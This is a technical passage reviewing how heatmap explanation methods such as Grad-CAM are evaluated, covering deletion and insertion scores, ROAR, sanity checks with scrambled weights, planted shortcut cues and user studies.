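The Grad-CAM paper concluded that Grad-CAM is more faithful than all existing methods. The ranking of methods supports this as far as occlusion is a fair standard, but every correlation in the table is low. If 0.254 is an ordinary Spearman correlation, one ranking accounts for about 6% (0.254 squared) of the variation in the other. A reader who used a Grad-CAM map to predict the effect of covering a region would often be wrong.

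The low figure does not prove that the maps are wrong about the network, because occlusion is also flawed. Occlusion maps change with the size of the patch. Selvaraju and colleagues tried six sizes, from 10 to 90 pixels a side, and preferred 35 for its balance of sharpness and smoothness. Covering one patch at a time also misses evidence that appears twice, like the two dogs. CAM, which divides the class score exactly, reached only 0.208, although on a network with a different final stage. The test therefore cannot distinguish an unfaithful map from one that is faithful in a different sense.

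Agreement with people was lower still. Grad-CAM's maps for a network that answers questions about pictures had a rank correlation of 0.136 with maps of where people looked to answer the same questions, over 1,374 question-image pairs. This was better than chance, and Selvaraju and colleagues found it surprisingly good for a network that had not been taught where to look.

### Deletion, insertion and average drop

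Later papers mostly replaced occlusion maps with scores that need no reference map. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced the two best-known scores and argued that boxes drawn by people cannot show what caused a decision. If a network recognises a car partly by the road beneath it, a map that includes the road is correct, but comparing the map with a box around the car would count the road as an error.

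Their deletion score works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels by their value in the heatmap.
2. Set the highest-ranked pixels to a constant value, a few at a time, until none are left.
3. Record the probability of the class after each step.
4. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed, and take the area under the curve. Lower is better, because removing pixels that matter should make the probability fall early.

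The insertion score reverses the process. It starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, highest-ranked first. Here a larger area is better.

For example, an image might have four equal regions, with a dog's head in A, its body in B, and grass in C and D. The network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9, and a heatmap ranks the regions A, B, C, D.

| Regions changed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
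|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability during deletion | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Probability during insertion | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.725 |

To get the area, we average each pair of neighbouring probabilities and then take the mean of the four results. For deletion, the averages are 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, so the area is 0.30. A map with the opposite ranking would score 0.725 on deletion and 0.30 on insertion, provided that blurred and deleted regions affect the network equally. Both scores depend only on the ranking, so maps with values of (1, 0.5, 0, 0) and (1, 0.99, 0.98, 0.97) can get the same result, though they look very different on a screen.

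Average drop, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues used to support Grad-CAM++, does depend on the values. It multiplies the image by the map, so that only highlighted regions stay bright, and measures the loss of confidence as a percentage:

$$\text{drop} = \frac{\max(0,\; P_c - P_c^{\text{masked}})}{P_c} \times 100.$$

With a map of (1, 0.5, 0, 0), the dog's head is unchanged, the body is half as bright and the grass is black. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.72, the drop is 20%. If it rises, the drop is zero. A second score is the share of images on which the probability rises. On the ImageNet validation images, the average drop was 36.84% for Grad-CAM++ and 46.56% for Grad-CAM.

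All these scores depend on what replaces the missing pixels. For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues replaced pixels with a constant value because a good network can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. For insertion, they started from a blurred image because a sharp-edged patch on a blank background can look like an object. An oval patch, for instance, might look like a balloon. They also noted that starting from a blurred image gives every method a higher score.

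Such choices may explain a large disagreement between papers. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, 2021) tested Grad-CAM on VGG-16 with ImageNet photographs, as did Petsiuk and colleagues and Li and colleagues. The three deletion scores are nearly the same, between 0.109 and 0.112, but the insertion scores are 0.61 for Petsiuk and colleagues, 0.54 for Li and colleagues and 0.20 for Poppi and colleagues. The eight CAM methods that Li and colleagues tested all scored between 0.532 and 0.553 on insertion. The set-up can apparently shift the score by 0.4, so a difference of 0.02 between methods means little.

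The shape of a map also affects its score. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that sharply concentrated maps do better on deletion, while spread-out maps do better on insertion because they restore secondary evidence sooner. It recommends deletion because its early steps stay close to the original image, whereas insertion starts far from it.

### Retraining on the masked images

A photograph with parts blacked out is unlike anything in the training set, so if the network's confidence falls, the cause may be the missing evidence or the strangeness of the image. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new ResNet-50 trained on images damaged in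 the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged images still held most of the information a network needs, so the first network failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar.

Their remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It computes a heatmap for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked pixels in each, trains a new network from scratch and measures its accuracy. If the highest-ranked pixels were the informative ones, even the new network should do badly. They repeat this with several fractions of the pixels removed and train five networks for each fraction.

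They tested the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. A deliberately wrong ranking put the 12 useless features first. Removing those features without retraining the model made accuracy fall quickly, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 were removed.

On three large image collections, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking of pixels. Two methods that combine many noisy copies of a map did much better. The study did not include Grad-CAM.

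ROAR's weakness is that the new network is not the one the map explains. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this, but argued that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. *GANMEX* (2020) objects that the results reflect which features matter in the dataset more than they reflect a particular model. In the example of the X-rays with a cross, a faithful map highlights the cross, ROAR removes it, and the new network learns to recognise the tumour instead. Accuracy stays high, so the faithful map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues describe the same effect for redundant features, whose importance may not show until all of them are removed. They suggest looking for a sudden fall in accuracy as the share of removed pixels increases.

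ROAR also favours smooth maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of removing pixels at random from photographs of birds. With half of each image gone, the new network was 71% accurate if the removed pixels were scattered and 28% accurate if they formed one rectangle. Neither choice of pixels depended on a model, but by ROAR's standard the rectangle was a far better explanation because removing it lowered accuracy more.

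They then blurred the maps of several explanation methods. Blurring can't add information about the network, because the filter doesn't use the network. Yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the score on ROAD, a variant that fills each gap with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels, in 78 of 81. Part of the improvement may be legitimate, because blurring can cancel noise in the maps. But that can't be the full explanation, because the random rectangle contains no signal to recover.

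The same paper illustrates this with an image that has two pixels and a label equal to the first. Depending on the model, half of the maps mark the first pixel as important and half mark the second. Removing the second pixel leaves the label readable, so the maps score poorly on average. If every map instead marks the first pixel, the maps contain no information about the model, but their ROAR score is perfect.

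This matters for class activation maps because they are smooth by construction. On CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM did slightly better on ROAR than the method proposed in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021). The paper suggests that smoothness may be the reason, and smoothing its own method's maps made the results similar. Song and colleagues found that blurring Grad-CAM's maps further had no clear effect.

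### Uninformative maps with good scores

Poppi and colleagues tested the metrics with a deliberately worthless map, Fake-CAM, which is 1 everywhere except in the top left corner, where it is 0. Multiplying an image by this map leaves the image almost the same, so the network's confidence hardly changes. They ran Fake-CAM on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The results for ResNet-50 are percentages.

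| Method | Average drop (lower is better) | Average increase (higher) | Deletion (lower) | Insertion (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.38 | 47.54 | 38.06 | 38.72 |
| Score-CAM | 8.61 | 46.00 | 13.33 | 54.16 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 12.82 | 40.63 | 14.10 | 53.51 |
| Grad-CAM | 32.99 | 24.27 | 17.49 | 48.48 |

Fake-CAM had the best average drop on all six networks tested and the best average increase on four. It scored poorly on deletion every time, because a constant map gives no useful order in which to remove pixels. It usually scored poorly on insertion too, but on VGG-16 it beat Grad-CAM, 35.70 to 19.56.

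The flaw in average drop is that nothing penalises a map for highlighting too much. Poppi and colleagues therefore combined it with two other measures in a score called ADCC. Complexity is the map's average value, so a map that highlights everything has a complexity of 1. Coherency is the correlation between the original map and a new map computed from the masked image. With all three expressed as fractions,

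$$\text{ADCC} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{\text{coherency}} + \dfrac{1}{1 - \text{complexity}} + \dfrac{1}{1 - \text{average drop}}}.$$

ADCC is a harmonic mean, so it is close to zero if any one of its parts is. One of those parts is one minus complexity. Fake-CAM's complexity is almost 1, so its ADCC is only 0.01%. Score-CAM did best on ResNet-50, with 78.14% against 75.27% for Grad-CAM. But part of that lead may arise because Score-CAM and average drop both rely on masked images.

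Domeniconi and colleagues designed HalfCAM to exploit ADCC. The map is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and another at 1. Its complexity is 0.5, its coherency is 1 because the map never changes, and the masked image is a darker copy of the original. If darkening doesn't lower the network's confidence, the formula gives 3 / (1 + 2 + 1) = 75%, almost exactly Grad-CAM's result on ResNet-50. In their tests on 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks, HalfCAM's ADCC was comparable to that of real methods.

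They proposed a replacement, ARCC, which uses ROAD instead of average drop. Their version of ROAD removes pixels in order of importance, then in the reverse order, and averages the difference in the network's confidence. A constant map does badly because neither order is better than the other. To check the metrics, they trained networks on artificial images in which only a small geometric shape revealed the class. ARCC agreed best with the correct maps. Average drop agreed least, both on these images and on FunnyBirds, an artificial set of birds with removable parts.

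ARCC's advantage over ROAD alone is less certain. On FunnyBirds the two were statistically indistinguishable. ARCC's complexity term favours small maps, and on the artificial shapes, some of which were very small, the correct maps were small too. A network that uses a whole scene would need a large map, which would get a lower ARCC score.

Papers still use the older scores despite these results. In 2025, Cai cited Fake-CAM as evidence that such metrics may not fully capture the quality of an explanation, and called for better ones. But Cai still relied mainly on ADCC and two confidence measures.

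### An impossibility theorem

For one large family of methods, a better formula cannot make the map a reliable guide to what happens when the image changes. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, published in PNAS in 2024, proved that maps from these methods can be no better than guessing for answering questions about how a model responds to changes, such as whether increasing a feature would raise or lower the output. The theorem concerns a model $f$, an input $x$ and one feature $j$ of the input, and it has four premises.

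1. The method is complete. It compares the input with a baseline, such as a black image or a collection of typical images, and the values $\Phi_j$ it gives to the features add up to the difference in output:
$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(\text{baseline})].$$
2. The method is linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the value it would get from its own function alone.
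3. The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes in question. A black image normally meets this condition.
4. The class of possible models is rich enough. It must contain models with the behaviour in question near the input and a simple piecewise linear shape elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

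Now suppose a user must decide between two possible behaviours near the input from the map alone. Specificity is the probability of correctly recognising the first behaviour, and sensitivity that of correctly recognising the second, each for the model on which the user does worst. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin toss already achieves 0.5 for both, so the map has added nothing.

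Two models with a single feature show why. Suppose the feature is 1 in the input and 0 in the baseline. In the first model, the output equals the feature. In the second, the output rises from 0 at the baseline to 1.1 when the feature is 0.9, then falls steadily, reaching 1 when the feature is 1 and 0.9 when it is 1.1. Both models output 1 for the input and 0 for the baseline, so any complete method must give the feature an attribution of 1 in both. But a small increase in the feature from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. The proof extends this to many features by using models that depend on only one of them near the input, and linearity ensures that the other features do not change that feature's attribution.

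Bilodeau and colleagues also found that attribution methods can fail outside the theorem's worst case. For a family of simple polynomials with random coefficients, a complete and linear attribution has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of three sets of small images and tested attributions for individual pixels. The two best-known complete and linear methods, integrated gradients and SHAP (which estimates Shapley values), performed about as well as guessing. So did the other methods they tried on images, including plain gradients.

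### Whether the theorem covers class activation maps

CAM and Grad-CAM do not meet the premises, but the reason depends on what we take the features to be.

If the features are pixels, the maps are not complete. A class activation map accounts for the class score minus the bias, while completeness requires accounting for the difference between the image's score and a baseline image's score. The two are equal only if the baseline's feature maps have no net effect on the score, and even a black image usually produces some activity. The theorem also assumes that the attribution depends only on the function the model computes, but a class activation map also depends on the network's internal layout. Rearranging the positions in the last grid just before the average would leave every class score the same but make the heatmap highlight different places.

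If the features are instead the values on the last grid of a ResNet, the map adds up, with a grid of zeros as the baseline. But the model being explained is then only the final stage, which is linear, so it fails the richness premise. The map is a reliable forecast in this case, because setting all the feature maps to zero at position $i$ lowers the class score by exactly $M_c(i)/N$. For a network like VGG-16, whose final stage is not linear, Grad-CAM generally does not add up.

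The theorem therefore does not prove that class activation maps fail, but the fact that it doesn't apply to them is no reason to trust them. A map that does not add up in terms of pixels also has no guarantee about pixels. The ResNet forecast is exact only for changes to the last grid, and editing a photograph cannot change just one position in that grid, because each pixel affects many positions.

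*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) later gave a more general result, a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are strongly correlated. Completeness here is a property of a ranking, not the adding-up condition. The proof covers any type of model, assuming only that equally good models can rely on different features. The result is not specific to heatmaps, but it is relevant to images because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

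### What remains possible

Bilodeau and colleagues identify two approaches that do work. A plain gradient correctly shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature, as long as the change is small enough. For larger changes, one can make the change and run the model again. Suppose the output can change at most $L$ times as fast as the feature, and we want to detect an effect of at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere within a distance $\delta$. Testing $n$ random values never gives a false alarm, and it finds a real effect with probability

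$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L = 1$, an effect of 0.01 and a range of 0.05, five runs give a probability of 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten pixels, such as those of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a probability above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. Occlusion applies the same idea with fewer runs because it changes one patch at a time and tries only one replacement for it, but its result holds only for that patch and that replacement.

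## Tests in which the right answer is known

Covering part of a photograph and running the network again shows how that region affects the output for that one image. To judge a heatmap method as a whole, researchers need to know what a correct heatmap would look like, and nobody knows this for an ordinary network. They therefore set up cases in which they know what to expect. A good map must change if they destroy what the network has learned, and it must highlight a particular corner if they train the network to rely on a mark there.

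### Scrambling the weights and the labels

An edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness, can outline a bird in a photograph without using a network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that some saliency maps look very similar to an edge detector's output. Because such maps might show nothing about the network, the researchers devised two tests of whether a map depends on what the network has learned.

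The first test replaces a network's weights with random numbers and checks whether the map changes. For a model as simple as $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, the gradient map is $(w_1, w_2)$, so new weights must give a new map. Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet. They randomized the weights in 17 steps, from the output layer down to the first layer, and recomputed the maps after each step. In a second version, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others unchanged. They also tested smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing.

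Plain gradients and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's weights were randomized, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps did not, even when every weight was random. Online workers judged Guided Grad-CAM maps in both of Selvaraju and colleagues' human studies, so much of the fine detail they saw would probably have looked the same with an untrained network.

A small example shows how a network with random weights can draw outlines. Suppose it has one filter $w$ of 3 by 3 weights, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest to get its output $l$. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the filter's result is positive and 0 elsewhere. Away from the border, the gradient at a pixel is

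$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1} \sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m} \, w_{km}.$$

In an evenly coloured region, all nine values of $a$ are the same, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, the pattern of ones and zeros changes and the gradient changes with it, so the edges show up whatever the weights are.

Some results depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. With integrated gradients, the bird remained visible after they scrambled several blocks, and the sizes of the values still correlated with those in the original map. But the signs had become random, so the rank correlation of the signed values fell to zero almost at once. The method multiplies gradients by pixel values, so the shapes in the image appear in the map even when the gradients are meaningless.

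Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on the measure. Adebayo and colleagues classed it as sensitive to the weights, but they also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images patch by patch. On that measure, the maps from Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM changed least. A likely reason is that Grad-CAM's maps are smooth and often have large areas near zero, so two of them can agree over much of the image even if their peaks differ.

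In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Its accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. If a map looks the same for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, it cannot explain how images relate to their labels. Gradients changed substantially, and Grad-CAM's maps broke into more separate patches. Guided backpropagation's maps changed somewhat but still marked most of each digit as evidence.

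### Why a good map may survive scrambling

The first scrambling step in a ResNet replaces only the final weights and leaves the feature maps unchanged. In the earlier example, one feature map was active only in the top left corner and the other only in the bottom right, so the class activation map is still zero in the other two corners whatever the new weights are. An exact map must therefore keep some of its old shape, and a method whose map changed completely would be wrong.

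Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, made this argument for deep networks in general: if the lower layers don't respond to part of an image, the layers above them can't either. They scrambled all the layers of VGG-16 above the twelfth and made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network, dividing it among the units in each layer. The heatmaps still marked the outline of a fish and ignored the surface of a lake.

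Scrambling one layer of a ResNet may do little, because skip connections carry values past the layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues scrambled one late layer of ResNet-34, the network's scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the original scores. The heatmap barely changed either, which was correct because the network's output had barely changed.

Strong activations also tend to stay important under random weights. Suppose a unit receives $n_L$ large inputs and $n_S$ small ones, all positive, and every large input is at least $K$ times every small one. If the weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero, the probability that the large inputs make a positive total contribution and the small inputs exceed it is at most

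$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi} \arctan\left( K \sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}} \right).$$

For equal numbers of inputs and $K = 10$, this is about 3%. So regions with strong activations will usually dominate a faithful map both before and after scrambling. The theorem covers a single unit, and Binder and colleagues rely on experiments to extend it to whole networks.

The opposite error is also possible, because noise scores well. One factor in the SSIM of two maps $A$ and $B$ is

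$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the maps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two maps of fresh random noise have a covariance of about zero, so their similarity is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, and this may be part of the reason that they pass.

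These two effects help explain a conflict between tests. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Binder and colleagues replaced the 30 highest-rated regions of each image with blurred copies and measured how the network's output fell. Guided backpropagation did much better on this test than plain gradients and integrated gradients, but worse than both when the network's weights were scrambled. Binder and colleagues accept that replacing regions has faults too, and that scrambling a model should affect its explanations. They advise using the scrambling test only to detect whether a map responds to the weights, not to rank the methods that pass.

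### Whether the choice of images decided the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, raised a different objection, that a trained and an untrained network can produce similar maps even if the method is sound. A trained network should rely on the digit in a picture of a handwritten digit, and an untrained one will also respond to it because the picture contains nothing else. ImageNet photographs may have the same problem, since many show one object in the centre.

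In the language of causal inference, the task is a confounder: it determines both what the network learns and which images the researchers test. Yona and Greenfeld therefore average over possible tasks. Write $S(x; M_t)$ for the map of image $x$ from a network trained on task $t$, and $S(x; M')$ for the map from an untrained network. The effect of training on the map is

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \left( S(x; M_t) - S(x; M') \right) P(t \mid x).$$

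If this is far from zero, the method responds to the model, even if the difference happens to vanish on one familiar task.

They then built tasks in which a trained and an untrained network ought to rely on different things. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to images of digits. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition, and each reached 99% accuracy. In another, they joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. A ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy on these pairs. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the part that determined the label, while maps from an untrained network highlighted both parts.

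So guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, and the broadest reading of the 2018 result is wrong. The result still matters in practice, because a user with ordinary photographs may not be able to tell a trained network from a scrambled one. Yona and Greenfeld also relied on example pictures, which are weaker evidence than a score over many images.

### What a pass is worth

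Neither reply tested Grad-CAM, so its pass stands. But a pass shows only that a map depends on the weights, and a map can depend on them in the wrong way. A program that used the weights to seed a random number generator and displayed the resulting noise would also pass, because its map would change completely whenever the weights or the training labels did, yet the map would explain nothing. Grad-CAM is much better than that, but as Taimeskhanov and colleagues note, it passes these checks and still highlights regions that cannot affect a network's output.

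*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to reporting such methods, calls the two checks necessary but not sufficient. The weight test remains in use. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it as a measure of fidelity and describes a variant that averages over noisy copies of the image. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) scrambles ten randomly chosen layers and reports one minus the absolute correlation between the old and new maps. A method that produced fresh noise each time would score almost 1, the best possible result, so using this score to rank methods has the weakness that Binder and colleagues identified.

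### Nearly the same map for two classes

The scrambling tests change the network and keep the class. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, kept the network and changed the class. An explanation of why a network chose one class should differ from the case for its second choice, so they measured how much the two maps overlap:

1. Take an image that the network classifies correctly, and make one map for its likeliest class and one for the second likeliest.
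2. Keep the highest 5% of pixels in each map.
3. Calculate what share of these pixels the two maps have in common.
4. Repeat for many images, and use a one-sided statistical test to see whether the median share is below 50%.

The threshold is lenient. Two random selections of 5% of the pixels would overlap by only about 5%, so a method can pass even if its maps overlap nearly ten times as much.

Williamson and colleagues sampled 1,000 validation images for each network and tested five existing methods. One of them, LayerCAM, weights each position of a feature map by the gradient at that position if the gradient is positive. The table shows whether each method's ImageNet maps passed as distinct.

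| Method | ConvNeXt | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | DenseNet-201, last convolution | DenseNet-201, last normalisation layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Ablation-CAM | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| LayerCAM | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Grad-CAM++ | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Score-CAM | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| CASE | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the main experiment, which used the last convolution of DenseNet, the existing methods failed in 10 of 20 method-network pairs. Using the normalisation layer instead would raise the total to 14. A failure means only that the test did not show the maps to be distinct, but the p-value was 1 in all but one of these cases, which happens when the overlap is clearly above half.

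Williamson and colleagues attribute the good results on DenseNet to its last convolution, where fewer than 20 feature maps are active for a typical class. But that layer supplies only 32 of the 1,920 feature maps that DenseNet-201's classifier uses. The normalisation layer just before the average pooling receives all 1,920, so a map made there accounts for far more of the class score. Four of the five existing methods failed on the normalisation layer, where the maps were more complete but less distinct.

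This result shows that a single class map often can't explain why the network favoured one class over the other. It doesn't prove that the maps misrepresent the network. A network's two most likely classes are often similar, such as two breeds of terrier, and the evidence for both may be on the dog's face. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM divides each class score exactly among the map's positions, apart from the cut-off, so heavily overlapping maps mean that the two scores draw on the same places. The coarse grid adds to the overlap, since 5% of a 7 by 7 map is about two and a half positions.

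CASE, the method that Williamson and colleagues propose, removes what the class has in common with its rivals. From the network's past errors, it finds the three classes that the network most often confuses with the chosen class $u$, and averages their gradients. If $\gamma_u$ is the gradient for $u$ and $\bar\gamma$ is that average, the method uses

$$\gamma_u^{\perp} = \gamma_u - \frac{\langle \gamma_u, \bar\gamma \rangle}{\lVert \bar\gamma \rVert^2} \, \bar\gamma,$$

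leaving aside a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The angle brackets stand for the sum of the products of matching entries. In a ResNet this amounts to taking the map for $u$ and subtracting a multiple of the rivals' average map.

Suppose one feature map has a value of 4 in the top left corner and another has a value of 4 in the bottom right, with zeros elsewhere. The chosen class gives them weights of 3 and 1, and a single rival gives them 3 and −1. The two class activation maps are (12, 0, 0, 4) and (12, 0, 0, −4), which both peak at the top left, although only the bottom right separates the classes. CASE subtracts a multiple of the rival's map, here (3 × 3 − 1 × 1) / (3² + 1²) = 0.8, which gives (2.4, 0, 0, 7.2), apart from a constant factor. This map peaks correctly at the bottom right, but the top left is still positive, although it adds the same amount to both class scores,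 and the map no longer adds up to the class score. Plain subtraction of the two maps would give (0, 0, 0, 8), which accounts exactly for the difference between the scores.

Williamson and colleagues also removed the top 5% of pixels and measured the fall in the network's confidence. On ResNet-50, the average fall was 0.141 for CASE and 0.136 for Grad-CAM, a difference that could easily be chance. On VGG-19, LayerCAM and Score-CAM did significantly better than CASE, with falls of 0.154 and 0.147 against 0.132. A map that leaves out evidence shared by two classes may separate them better but do worse on this measure, because the network's confidence can depend heavily on that evidence.

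### Training a network to rely on a false cue

Heatmaps are supposed to help people discover that a network has learned a shortcut. Researchers test this by planting a shortcut themselves. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. As the shortcut, they added either a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single class.

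They then checked that the network relied on the cue by adding it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counting how often the answer switched to the cue's class. They treated the network as dependent on the cue if the answer switched more than 85% of the time. Their comparison networks switched less than 10% of the time for every cue.

The study covered plain gradients, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of an image. It did not include Grad-CAM. Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM to compare each map with an ideal one that marked only the cue. These are the results for images with the hospital tag.

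| Method | Hand X-rays, network relies on tag | Hand X-rays, network ignores tag | Dogs, network relies on tag | Dogs, network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag when the network relied on it, but they also seemed to mark it when the network did not use it. When the tag was not used, the plain gradient came closer to the ideal map for the dog photographs. Someone who saw the tag highlighted could easily conclude that a sound network was relying on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background. A heatmap can show which regions a network uses, but not which qualities of those regions, such as blur, affect its decision.

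Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps were no use for detecting reliance on the tag or the stripes when a user didn't know about the cue and looked only at images without it. They also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed network for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine learning model before. Only some participants learned about possible false cues beforehand.

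For networks that relied on a cue, the median answer was 4 among people who saw only the network's predictions and 3 among those who also saw SmoothGrad maps, whether or not they knew about possible cues. The maps made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the network. The median fell below 3, to 2, only among people who knew about the possible cues and used TCAV, a method that measures how much a network depends on a concept the user names in advance.

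In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) criticized the similarity scores. They compared ideal heatmaps with pure noise in a simple task where the cue was a planted stripe. The ideal maps had an SSIM of 1.000 with the correct answer and the noise had 0.965, so a high SSIM doesn't prove that a map highlights the cue.

Their alternative replaces the human viewer with a second network, a classifier. For each cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on heatmaps from 70 networks of each kind, then tested whether it could tell from the heatmaps of the remaining 60 which networks relied on the cue. Guessing would be right half the time. With integrated gradients on dSprites, a set of simple flat shapes, the classifier was right 80% of the time for a planted square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise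 over the whole image. On 3dshapes, a set of rendered solid objects, it was right at least 98.7% of the time for each cue.

The classifier also succeeded on 3dshapes images that had no cue and belonged to classes unrelated to it, where people could see no sign of a problem in the maps. So heatmaps can contain information about a shortcut that viewers cannot use. But this is far from a practical detector, because the classifier was trained on 140 networks whose dependence on that cue was already known, and a hospital with one suspect network has nothing comparable. Cardozo and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM. Domeniconi and colleagues' more recent test with planted shapes covered CAM methods but did not measure whether people could find the cue.

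### What people can do with a heatmap

*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review of research on saliency maps, identifies two kinds of task in user studies. People either decide something about the image, such as whether it shows a tumour, or judge the AI, such as which class it will choose or whether it is biased. A merely plausible map may help people decide about the image, but they need a faithful one to judge the AI.

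The review of 68 user studies found that heatmaps sometimes improved performance, but also commonly made no difference or made it worse. They helped more often in tasks about the AI than in tasks about the image. In tasks about the AI they helped mostly when the AI was wrong, and in tasks about the image mostly when it was right, so a heatmap can help someone understand an error without helping them correct it.

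*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) tested, with 1,150 participants, whether people could learn from heatmaps to predict a network's answers. The benefit varied widely between tasks, and the usual automatic scores for faithfulness were poor predictors of which methods helped people. Even a real improvement on deletion or a similar score may therefore be of no use to the person reading the map.

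Adebayo and colleagues report that a large study of image tasks by Nguyen and colleagues (2021) found heatmaps no more effective than showing users the most similar training images. Williamson and colleagues cite HIVE, a set of human studies from 2021, as evidence that visual explanations can increase people's trust even when the model is wrong.

The best-known comparison in medicine, *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta and colleagues, 2022), tested seven saliency methods against regions that radiologists had drawn around signs of disease. Grad-CAM generally located the signs better than the other methods, but all seven did significantly worse than a separate group of radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for signs that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places, as might be expected because its maps are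 coarse.

This benchmark measures plausibility, because it compares maps with where radiologists look. An accurate map may therefore score low because the network relies on a shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues, for example, cite a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner.

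## A stable map and a stable prediction are different things

A heatmap is stable if it changes little when the image changes in a way that should not matter, such as the addition of faint noise. A network's prediction can be stable in the same sense, but the stability of one does not guarantee the stability of the other.

For a class activation map there is a real link, but it runs in only one direction. Singh, Kumari and colleagues, in *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, showed that if a map's values add up to the class score, the score cannot change by more than the map does. In a ResNet, where the class score is the mean of the map plus a bias, the inequality for an image $x$ and an altered copy $x'$ is

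$$|S_c(x) - S_c(x')| \le \frac{1}{N} \sum_i |M_c(i; x) - M_c(i; x')|.$$

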